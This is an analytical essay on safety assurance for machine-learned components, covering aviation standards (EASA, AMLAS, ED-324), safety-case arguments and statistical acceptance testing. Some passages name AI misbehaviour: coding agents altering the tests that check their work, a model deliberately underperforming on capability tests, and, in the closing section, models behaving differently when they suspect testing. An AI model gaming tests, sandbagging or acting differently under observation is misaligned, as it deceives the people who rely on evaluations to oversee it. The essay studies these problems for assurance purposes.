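The British nuclear industry went further in the early 1990s. Engineers at the utility Nuclear Electric did not want to trust the tools that translated a reactor protection system's source code into binary. The utility's paper *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* outlines a highly automated way to show that the binary code in the system's memory chips was equivalent to the source.

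Regulators have therefore already accepted compiled code as evidence, though hardly anybody reads it. They could do so because people still read the source code. The definition of the programming language also specified what each statement had to do once compiled, so an engineer could recognise a compiler error. Many projects use the same compiler, and any of them may expose a mistake in it, whereas a newly trained network has no service record.

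The parallel with learned components depends on what the learned component does:

| | Compiled program | Network that reproduces the collision table | Runway camera network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it translates | Source code | The lookup table | Nothing comparable |
| What fixes the right answer | The language definition | The table's entry | A label, for images that have one |
| How engineers check the result | Tests, and verification of added code at level A | Comparison at every listed encounter | Tests on a sample of images |

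The collision network fits the precedent well because the table takes the place of source code. For the runway camera, the closest equivalent is the training data, but a million labelled photographs do not determine the correct answer for a new one. Even if reviewers could read the camera network's weights, they would have nothing to compare them with.

Ferris and Bonilla apply the compiler precedent to AI-written code, and they too consider it limited. A coding agent has to guess what a vague request means, works on systems that change as it acts, and may alter the tests that check its work, so reading the request is a poor substitute for reading the code. But the code is hard to review only because there is too much of it, so a reviewer can still pick out the most dangerous parts and read those.

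### The central argument

The case for finding substitutes applies to learned components in high-hazard uses, and has three premises:

1. High-hazard uses demand failure rates that are too low to show by testing alone.
2. Inspection supplied the confidence that testing could not.
3. Nobody can inspect a learned component well enough to get that confidence.

Anyone who makes a strong claim about a learned component therefore needs another source of confidence or has to give up the claim.

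Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about a billion hours of testing without a failure. Neural networks are even harder to test because, as ONR explains, their output can change abruptly between similar inputs, so a fault can lie between two tests that both pass. This argument against testing holds only for strong claims, and few learned components need a rate like 10⁻⁹. A network with a pilot or a second system behind it might need only 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, though the backup must then meet the hardest target. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing can support modest claims if the tests are a random sample of real use and something reliable judges the results, but they add that the usual ways of benchmarking AI do not meet these conditions.

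An operator could also start with a small fleet and build up experience from year to year. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is sound only if people had good reason to trust the system before it entered service. Even then, the earliest users bear more of the risk.

The premise about inspection is the weakest of the three. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, engineers examine the design until they are confident that it contains few or no faults, and a feasible amount of testing then provides the remaining confidence needed. The nuclear regulators agree that testing the finished code is not enough to judge software, and they also want evidence about how the developer worked and whether the staff were competent. But ONR found no detailed theory linking the results of review techniques to system reliability, and no explicit validation of the standards that require those techniques. The experiments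 on code reading have the same gap. Perhaps airliners are safe mainly because of simple designs, backups and prompt investigation of every incident.

Bloomfield and Rushby point to the safety record of commercial aircraft, but that record reflects everything the industry does, including grounding a fleet when something goes wrong. It therefore supports only the claim that inspection contributed an unknown share of the confidence. The argument still holds, because a regulator who does not know the size of that share cannot assume it was small.

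One objection to the third premise is that reviewers can read everything that went into a network, even if they cannot read the network itself. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, base much of their method on checking these inputs, including the requirements and the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. Such checks are useful, but they do not reveal what the network learned. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of developers who remove race from the training data to prevent racial bias. The network may still pick up the same pattern from postal codes. A reviewer could read every field, confirm that race was absent and still be wrong about the result. Research into what goes on inside networks may eventually weaken the premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby judged in 2025 that it was still some way from providing the understanding that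 assurance needs.

A more philosophical objection is that regulators already trust people, such as pilots, without being able to inspect their brains. For highly autonomous systems, ONR suggests asking what one would ask of a person, such as whether they can explain a decision and learn from a challenge. But examiners have long experience of how people fail, and ONR expects machine learning to fail in less predictable ways than either people or ordinary software. Airlines also put two pilots in the cockpit, with instruments and warnings, rather than rely on one pilot's licence for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

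One option is to give up the strong claim, as Collins Aerospace did with its altitude adviser, which the pilot can ignore. Those who want to keep the claim have to make sure that the substitute measures the right thing. On the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied, several monitors confirmed that intermediate backup steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. The pass rate in another report counted only checks that produced a result, so a check that never ran could not lower it.

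### Two responses

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two responses to this argument by how much credit the safety case gives the learned component. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to earn full credit for the component through careful training, internal restrictions and automated examination. In the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, the safety case gives the component as little credit as possible. Safety then rests on guards, which are simpler parts that engineers build and inspect in the ordinary way. The guards check or override the component while it runs. The two perspectives are ends of a continuum, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect many systems to need some of both.

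The dependability perspective has a long history. Engineers developed very similar methods for bought-in software of uncertain origin that they wanted to use but could not assess in the usual way. The approach works best when the guard can get the information it needs without AI. For example, an uncrewed aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. Whatever the network does, a conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft strays and a conventional guidance system can bring it back, and reviewers can read the code of both.

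Guarding a self-driving car is much harder because the guard has to detect pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning. If the guard relies on the main system's detection of pedestrians, neither will protect a pedestrian the main system misses. Simple automatic braking avoids this dependence, but it does not cover every hazard, and frequent unnecessary hard braking is unpleasant and may be dangerous.

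Trustworthiness matters most where a guard would have the same perception problems as the system it protects. Bloomfield and Rushby call work on trustworthiness good practice but do not think it can yet support strong claims about perception. They also criticize its supporters for often misjudging both the possible harm and the confidence needed to rule it out. The two perspectives are closer in practice than their names suggest, because McDermid and colleagues, though more optimistic, do not ask anyone to trust the learned component in isolation. Their safety case for that component is part of a larger one for the whole system, which has to plan for objects that the network misses or misidentifies.

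In the runway example, a conventional program could compare the network's answer with satellite navigation and a map of the airport. This would catch an error of 300 metres but might miss one of 20 metres, which can put a wheel on the grass. A program that reliably caught the smaller error would have to locate the runway so precisely that the airline would hardly need the network. Until someone builds such a program, confidence about small errors has to come from the network itself, even if its designers would prefer not to trust it.

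## Structured arguments and records of training

If confidence about the runway network's small errors has to come from the network itself, its developer must work out what would justify that confidence. DO-178C is little help because it works as a checklist. The developer shows that the work has met each objective but does not have to explain why that is enough. Argument-based assurance also requires that explanation, and a reviewer can reject the reasoning even when every item of evidence is in order.

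An argument is useful because it shows what the other evidence has to establish and where that evidence falls short, though writing one produces no new facts about the component. If a developer writes "the test images represent the airports where the aircraft will fly", a reviewer can ask which airports the images show and how many were taken in snow. If nobody knows, the reviewer has found a gap in the safety case.

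Engineers often draw the argument as a branching diagram, with the assumptions at the side. They also reuse arguments as patterns, which are diagrams with blanks to fill in. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends patterns as a way to spread good practice, but warns that a reused argument can be dangerous in the wrong setting. Developers can also fill in the blanks without thinking, as they might with a checklist.

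### AMLAS, stage by stage

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a set of such patterns for learned components and a method for filling them in. Their example is a neural network that finds stop signs in pictures from a car's camera. The developer goes through six stages, often more than once, and each stage contributes part of the argument.

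In Stage 1, the scoping stage, safety engineers decide what the car needs from the network, whatever technology is inside it. In the example, the network must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the reported position of a real sign must be within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These numbers make sense only together with the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames would be a phantom stop sign about every three seconds, so the software that decides when to brake has to ignore isolated detections. If the 95% figure is an average over all frames, a network could meet it while missing one sign in twenty completely, because all the frames of one sign tend to fail together, perhaps because the sign has a sticker on it. A reviewer can find that weakness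 by reading a single sentence, since the requirements for a learned component are still as readable as any others.

In Stage 2, the developer translates the requirements into terms that suit machine learning. The network must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and how well the box drawn around each sign overlaps the correct box. Overlap is measured in pixels, so the developer must also show that a network with this score locates signs to within 1.2 metres. The score must hold across varying levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Experts review these requirements, or engineers test them by simulating a car whose network just meets them.

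Stage 3 concerns the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the car is for British roads but the images come from Germany, so the developer has to remove signs that don't exist in Britain. The set also has too few images of heavy rain, so the developer adds synthetic ones. The developer then sets aside some images for verification and keeps them away from the people who train the network.

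In stage 4, the developer trains the network and logs every important choice and the reason for it. Because training involves chance, every run produces a different network. Several may pass the internal tests, and the developer picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false ones.

In stage 5, the chosen network is tested on the images that the development team hasn't seen. These deliberately include many hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. For some networks, a program can also prove that simulated fog below a certain level would not change the network's answer for a given image. These proofs cover only the images in the test set, and the programs cannot yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

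In Stage 6, the developer moves the network onto the car's own computer. A lighter software library there may store the weights less precisely, so the developer repeats the tests. The developer also plans how to monitor the network in use and what the car should do if the network stops meeting its requirements.

### An argument for the runway camera

The same stages give a short argument for the runway network. The top claim is that the network makes no more than one dangerous error in 100,000 landings at the listed airports in the permitted weather.

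| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The target, airports and weather limits are right for this aircraft | Hazard analysis, description of the autopilot |
| 2. Requirements | A network that meets a stated limit on position error meets the target | Geometry of the approach, simulated landings |
| 3. Data | The images cover the airports and conditions, with correct runway positions | Counts of images by condition, survey data, checks on labels |
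| 4. Learning | The training choices were sound | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The network meets the limit on images its developers had not seen | Independent test results |
| Where a reviewer once read the code | The network also meets the limit on images nobody has tested | Only what stages 3 to 5 provide |
| 6. Deployment | The network behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer | Repeated tests, monitoring plan |

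With a conventional program, reviewers could read the code to check cases that no test contains. The argument contains no substitute for that, but it confines the problem to one row, where everyone can see what the evidence has to show.

### What learning assurance adds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the evidence for that row "learning assurance". Its March 2024 concept paper defines the term as planned, systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component should meet its requirements, generalise (work on inputs it has not met before) and be robust (keep working under disturbance). The paper's partly worked examples include a visual landing guidance system from the company Daedalean, so the runway camera is a realistic example.

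Engineers usually draw software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for the data, training and checks on the trained network, making a W. The developer has to define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network should work. For the runway camera, this would include the sun's height, visibility, runway width and blur from vibration. The developer then sets requirements for the data, checks the images and labels against them, trains the network and tests it on a separate set of images. Finally, the developer shows that converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not degraded its performance.

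To check that the data are complete, EASA suggests, among other methods, dividing the domain into boxes and counting the images in each. The number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of features. The six features in the stop sign example, with three or four levels each, already give 1,728 combinations, and ten more features with three levels each would give over 100 million. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes providing this evidence of completeness as a significant engineering hurdle. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list all the backgrounds an image might have, and that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work. The method therefore still relies on a good deal of human judgement, applied to tables of images instead of code.

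EASA asks that tests of the network's performance cover every pair of conditions. This is far more practical, since the six stop sign features have only 183 pairs of levels. But a test set can cover every pair and still omit the hidden sign in fog and low light, which combines three conditions. EASA does want the separate stability checks, which measure how the output reacts to small disturbances such as sensor noise, to cover the whole domain.

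EASA also wants developers to provide a generalisation bound, which is a mathematical limit on how much worse the network can do in service than in training. One well-known bound for the gap between the two error rates is

gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training images, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns a network of this design could fit. If d and n are both one million, the formula gives a gap of about 0.83, so a network that made no errors in training might still be wrong on about 83% of new images. Reducing the gap to 10⁻⁵ would take about 270 quadrillion images. Real networks usually do much better than the bound, but a safety case needs a guarantee. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too large for neural networks, and says that developers can instead derive one from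 a large separate test set.

The missing row therefore depends on statistical testing. Christensen and colleagues point out that such testing cannot satisfy EASA's objectives alone, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet the objectives.

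### What reviewers read, and where the rules stand

EASA's concept paper is guidance, but the agency has begun turning it into rules with a proposal called NPA 2025-07. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, dates the proposal to 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It was open to comment for three months, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list of recent work includes the first proposal but not the second.

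In June 2026 the agency also published a draft third issue of the concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that operate with remote human supervision or none (EASA, 2026). The comment period ended on 12 August.

Industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft. The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it excludes software levels A and B. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming for publication in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting reports to follow in mid-2027.

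Carmakers already have published guidance in ISO/PAS 8800:2024, which SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes as covering safety over the whole life of an AI system. A PAS, or publicly available specification, lets the standards body ISO publish guidance before it has a full international standard.

| Document | Main things a reviewer reads | Status in early December 2026 |
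|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Learning assurance plan, operational design domain, data checks, training records, test and robustness results | Issue 02 in use as guidance; Issue 03 still a proposal |
| NPA 2025-07 | Classification of the system, operational domain, risk assessment, provisions for human users | Proposed rules |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Requirements for performance and data, records of development, test results, all scaled to the software level | Draft |
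| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI system, data records, test results, and an argument that connects them | Published in 2024 |

None of these documents requires a reviewer to read the weights. The FAA works case by case and has asked for similar material. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins Aerospace began seeking approval for its altitude adviser with a paper on the network's design, the conditions it was intended for, its training data and process, and its test results.

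The runway camera might fall under EASA's initial ban on learned items at level A or B. Developers cannot avoid the ban by assigning an item a lower level on the grounds that it is part of a larger learned component. If an error by the network could cause a crash by itself, even perfect records would not get it approved.

### From a good process to a good network

Most learning assurance consists of evidence about how people built the network, from which reviewers have to infer that the network is good. This inference has some merit. Aviation already relies on records of process, as when the FAA samples DO-178C files. Such records can also reveal faults that don't show up in test results. Suppose a developer films a hundred landings and divides the frames at random between training and testing. Almost every test image is then nearly identical to a training image from one frame earlier or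 later, and the network scores very well because it has, in effect, already seen the test images. EASA says that the two sets should have no data point in common, but neighbouring frames are different data points and would pass that check. A reviewer can see the problem by reading how the developer divided the images.

The inference in the other direction, from good records to a safe network, is much weaker. Suppose two training runs with the same data and settings produce networks A and B. Both pass every test, but B mistakes a wet road for the runway at one airport. Their training records are practically identical, so the records can't establish that A is safe, because they would equally establish that B is. In conventional software development, people read the code as part of the process and might have noticed the difference. Training a network has no equivalent step, so it lacks what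 was the closest link between the process and the product.

EASA partly addresses this by requiring the developer to show that training is reproducible and to analyse how much the network changes when the training data or the random starting weights change. If fifty training runs give nearly the same position for nearly every image, the chosen network is less likely to be unusually bad by chance. But all fifty could make the same mistake if none of the training images shows a wet road.

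Process records are therefore more useful for rejecting a network than for accepting one. They can show that a test result is worthless, and reviewers should not give up that check. But they give no reason to believe that a network's failure rate is 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻³. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes its view that black-box systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions, and that calling a system AI doesn't justify less control or understanding. Applied strictly, this would rule out the runway camera at any level.

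Experience with AMLAS is encouraging but limited. Teams have used it for a wildfire alert system, emergency braking for pedestrians and a program that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. On the sepsis project, the first two stages were the hardest, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what unsafe treatment was. Another team applied AMLAS to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Once the software was in use, they discovered dangerous situations that the original hazard analysis had missed, such as a correct diagnosis with too little of the tissue marked. They then reassessed the hazards, as AMLAS provides for, but the safety argument had been incomplete when people started relying on it.

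Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating the method through case studies, which will give qualitative results. They list basic open questions, including how to define precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements. Nobody has yet shown that networks with such an argument fail less often than networks without one.

### How arguments have failed

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent *Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The people involved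 had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

Nimrod's reviewers could read the reports they needed and inspect the duct and the fuel pipes. The failure came from people who already believed the conclusion, and a structured argument can make that worse by giving the belief a professional appearance. Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, in a shorter and plainer form that concentrates on the real risks. One disaster is also weak evidence of how often safety cases fail.

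Some evidence suggests that bad reasoning is not confined to Nimrod. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked for logical errors in real safety arguments and used them to compile a list for reviewers. One error is to treat a lack of evidence for a hazard as evidence that there is no hazard. Another is to generalise from too few cases, for example by concluding that a runway network with no dangerous errors in 1,000 landings must be safe for 100,000. The study shows that fallacies get into real safety cases, but it can't show how many of them reviewers miss, because the sample was small and nobody knew in advance how many errors it contained.

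Some researchers have tried to replace the reviewer's general impression with a number by assigning a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and calculating the confidence in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed these methods and found cases where the methods gave implausible answers. Proponents had usually supported a method with an example where the result looked reasonable, instead of a controlled experiment or a comparison with past systems. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

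The reliability of argument review has been measured much less well than that of code reading. An equivalent of Basili and Selby's experiment would test working assessors on a mix of sound safety arguments and ones with known flaws, some of them fatal, and count how many flaws they catch and how many sound arguments they reject. None of the work on Nimrod, fallacies, confidence calculations or AMLAS does this. A regulator who accepts a structured argument in place of code review is therefore replacing a method whose measured success rate is mediocre with one that has no comparable figure.

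### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby have proposed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way to write safety cases that addresses each of these failures, at least in theory.

It guards against fallacies by allowing only a few kinds of step and making the author state why each one works. In the runway argument, the step from "the network passed on unseen images" to "the network will work in service" would need an extra claim that there are enough test images and that they match real landing conditions. If the smaller claims and the extra claim are all true, the larger claim must also be true. The author has to state the extra claim, but it could still be false.

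Authors also have to ask how much more likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This test is useful for training records. The log for network A would look the same whether or not the network mistakes wet roads for runways, so it is almost no evidence either way, however long it is. The reviewer judges whether the argument is sound before considering any overall confidence figure, so that judgement does not rely on the calculations that Graydon and Holloway criticised.

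Assurance 2.0 requires people to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. This is meant to counter the assumption that the system is safe. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. The argument's author adds the defeater next to the claim it challenges, and it stays there until somebody answers it with evidence or changes the claim. The aim is to reach a point where no credible new information would overturn the decision.

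Developers have begun to apply structured arguments to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument, in which the developer claims that a model is safe to release because it lacks the skill to do serious harm in cyberattacks. The developer identifies ways attackers might use the model, designs test tasks that stand in for the difficult parts, and reports that the model failed them. From these failures, the developer concludes that the model cannot give attackers dangerous help.

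An obvious defeater for that step is that the testers did not get the best out of the model. An attacker with better software tools, more attempts or extra training for the model might succeed where they failed. A reviewer could handle it as follows:

1. The reviewer attaches the defeater to the step from failing the tasks to lacking the ability. The test results themselves may be perfectly accurate.
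2. The developer responds with a new claim, that no realistic attacker could get much more out of the model than the testers did. As evidence, a second team repeats the tasks with better tools, more time and further training of the model.
3. If the model still fails, the reviewer looks for defeaters to the response. For example, the model may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly.
4. If the model succeeds at a task that matters, the defeater stands. The developer has to abandon the claim of inability and argue from something else, such as safeguards against misuse.

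The first new facts about the model come from the second team's tests in step 2, but perhaps nobody would have asked for those tests without the defeater. A close equivalent for the runway network is that its test images came from the same few flights as its training images.

Recording a problem in the notation doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. The open Nimrod hazards were also on file, and the safety case still went ahead. Much depends on who looks for defeaters and whether they want to find any. A developer can look thorough by listing several weak ones and answering them all. Gohar and colleagues, who reviewed 46 papers, describe current practice as ad hoc and poorly documented, and warn that it leaves room to game an audit. They propose a standard card for each defeater that records who raised it, why it matters, where it applies, how the developer responded and what risk remains.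 They have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet tested them with other users.

*Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyberattacks and still found it hard to quantify confidence in the result. Trying to do so did improve the safety case, because estimating how far to trust each claim meant looking more closely at what supported it.

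## Statistical acceptance testing

Testers can measure a component's failure rate, whereas confidence in an argument is hard to express as a number. In statistical acceptance testing, they run the finished component on cases chosen at random from its operational profile, which describes the situations it will meet in use and how often each occurs. If the component fails rarely enough, they can claim at a stated level of confidence that its failure rate is below a stated limit. They don't need to look inside the component, so the method works as well on a neural network as on hand-written code.

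Other kinds of testing look similar but cannot support this claim. Developers who are debugging choose the cases most likely to cause trouble and change the program whenever it fails. A network might fail half of those cases but only one real landing in a million. Coverage tests are designed to run every part of the code, however rarely that part runs in service. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or images, often assembled from whatever was available, and a score of 99% is an average over that set. A network might pass the entire benchmark and still fail every wet evening. The AMLAS stop sign tests cannot support the claim either, because they include a disproportionate number of hard cases.

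### How many landings it takes

Suppose the runway network makes a dangerous error in a fraction p of landings. It gets through one randomly chosen landing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent landings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want an unacceptable network to have little chance of passing. For a confidence level C they allow it a chance of 1 − C, so they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solve for n:

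n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 (the runway target) | about 299,600 | about 460,500 |

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives a rule of thumb for the same result: 3 divided by the failure rate for 95% confidence, or 4.6 divided by the failure rate for 99%.

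The runway test would be slow but possible. If 100 airliners each made four landings a day with the network running but not steering, the test would take a little over three years. A simulator would be quicker, provided its images were realistic enough.

"99% confidence" means that a network with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 or worse would have had at most a 1% chance of passing. A network that passed does not necessarily have a 99% chance of being good enough. For example, if a company submitted 100 networks that all just missed the target, about one would pass even though none were good enough.

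Good networks can also fail the test. One with a true error rate of 1 in a million, ten times better than the target, would still have a 37% chance of making at least one error in 460,500 landings. Testers can allow for this by accepting one error, which raises the number of landings to about 663,800, but they have to decide this before the test starts. If they plan for no errors, see one, and then extend the test to 663,800 landings, a network exactly at the target error rate has a 1.6% chance of passing instead of 1%. Each further extension raises that chance again.

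### The limits found in 1993

Two papers published in 1993 showed that this method cannot reach the failure rates that aviation demands of its most critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

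t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10,000. To justify claiming an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first have to observe a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion using the standard statistics of life testing. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter. The expected test time is 1.14 million years on one computer and 114 years on 10,000, and they note that cost rarely allows more than ten computers. These times are the average wait for a single failure, and one failure is too little evidence for a firm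 conclusion.

Repairing the program after each failure does not remove the limit. Testing tends to reveal large faults first, so each repair improves the program less than the last and the next fault takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from one experimental program in which testers had removed six bugs. They calculated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

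They allow an exception for slow systems. If a system gets one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, even testing to the 10⁻⁹ target takes only 1.3 years. A flight control computer gets ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time. The runway network is closer to the slow case because each flight has only one landing, although judging a simulated landing would take far longer than a tenth of a second.

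Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing hazardous systems to depend less on software. British nuclear guidelines at the time took this approach by prohibiting safety cases based on a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. A plant that needed a lower figure had to add a separate safety system, though the two failure probabilities can be multiplied to get the combined figure only if the systems fail independently.

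Nuclear engineers can and do test for failure rates like 10⁻⁴. A report for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes an automated platform that fed signals to a test reactor's digital control system and checked when it produced a trip signal. The researchers used the results to estimate the control system's failure probability per demand. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes a way to estimate reliability from software running on simulated hardware, which might let engineers test very large numbers of copies at once. That would remove the problem of time, but engineers would have to show that the simulated hardware behaves like real hardware.

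### What prior confidence adds, and where it came from

The 1993 limits apply to an observer who knows nothing else about the program. An engineer who has read the program knows more, and can use Bayesian inference to take that knowledge into account. The engineer starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as test results come in.

A full prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for so much detail. When a test has produced no failures, the invented details can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead makes only one or two statements that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is no more than 1 in a million". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

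Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out this worst case for driverless cars. Suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some strict goal ε, and wants to claim that it is below a less strict limit p. The worst prior puts all of the confidence on a system that only just meets the goal and all of the doubt on one that only just misses the limit. After n tests without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

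θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the runway network, p is 1 in 100,000. If the goal is 1 in a million, the formula gives these numbers for reaching 99% confidence:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free landings needed |
|---|---|
| 98% | about 78,100 |
| 90% | about 266,400 |
| 50% | about 510,600 |
| 10% | about 754,700 |
| None | No number is enough |

This confidence is the probability that the claim is true, a stronger result than the ordinary formula gives, so someone with a weak prior needs more than 460,500 landings to reach it. Someone with no prior confidence cannot reach it, because the worst case is then a network that certainly misses the limit and has passed by luck.

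Bloomfield and Rushby give a rough idea of what inspection used to contribute. After n hours without a failure, an assessor who is 95% confident that a conventionally engineered system has no faults can expect another 10n failure-free hours. In Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, the observer with no prior knowledge had only a 1 in 11 chance of seeing another 10n failure-free hours. At the same 10-to-1 ratio, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing could support 100,000 hours of service in the first year of a gradual introduction.

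The 95% came largely from people examining the design and the code. For a learned component, it has to come from somewhere else, most obviously the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini show that a track record supports little. If a method has succeeded on all of n previous projects and nobody knows anything else about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, but a success here means a network found to have an error rate below 1 in a million, and establishing that takes millions of landings for each network.

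The developer also cannot make up for missing evidence by overstating prior confidence. Suppose the developer claims 98% prior confidence and stops after 78,100 failure-free landings, but the evidence justified only 50%. The formula then gives 67% confidence in the runway target, not 99%, and the test results would not reveal the difference.

Zhao and colleagues propose basing the prior on simpler safety subsystems that stop the car when something goes wrong, because people can still verify those by conventional means. This is reasonable, but the confidence then comes from inspecting a different component, and it does not extend to the small runway errors that a conventional monitor misses.

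### Cases that match real use

The formula assumes that the tests come from the same mix of situations as the landings in service. Ladkin insists on this strictly and gives two examples. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. A buyer could reproduce the old pattern of use almost exactly but occasionally send that combination, and the software would then fail at a rate that couldn't be predicted from its history. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

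With a network, the mismatch may be much less dramatic. Suppose the runway camera fails in 1 of every 1,000 landings on wet evenings and never at any other time. If wet evenings make up 1% of landings, its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, which just meets the target. If the airline starts flying somewhere rainier, where wet evenings make up 5% of landings, the rate rises to five times the target even though the network hasn't changed. Estimating the profile is therefore part of the evidence, and reviewers can at least read that part.

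Unlike the runway camera, an AI model that can reason about its own situation may suspect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. It may also suspect this and behave as usual, so the suspicion alone does not show that its test results are misleading.

If a model can suspect that it is being tested, its test results no longer automatically carry over to real use. A hypothetical model might suspect a test in 96% of cases and behave perfectly whenever it does. If testers run 4,603 cases without a failure, only about 184 of them provide evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Those 184 cases show with 99% confidence only that its failure rate in that condition is below about 1 in 40, whereas the full set seemed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

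The original claim may survive if the model suspects a test just as often in ordinary work, because the tests then resemble real use in this respect. Testers cannot solve the problem by discarding the cases where the model wrote that it suspected a test, because the remaining 4% may be unusually easy or dull, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Running more tests of the same kind does not help either. Testers need cases that the model cannot tell from real work, or evidence that its suspicion does not change its behavior.

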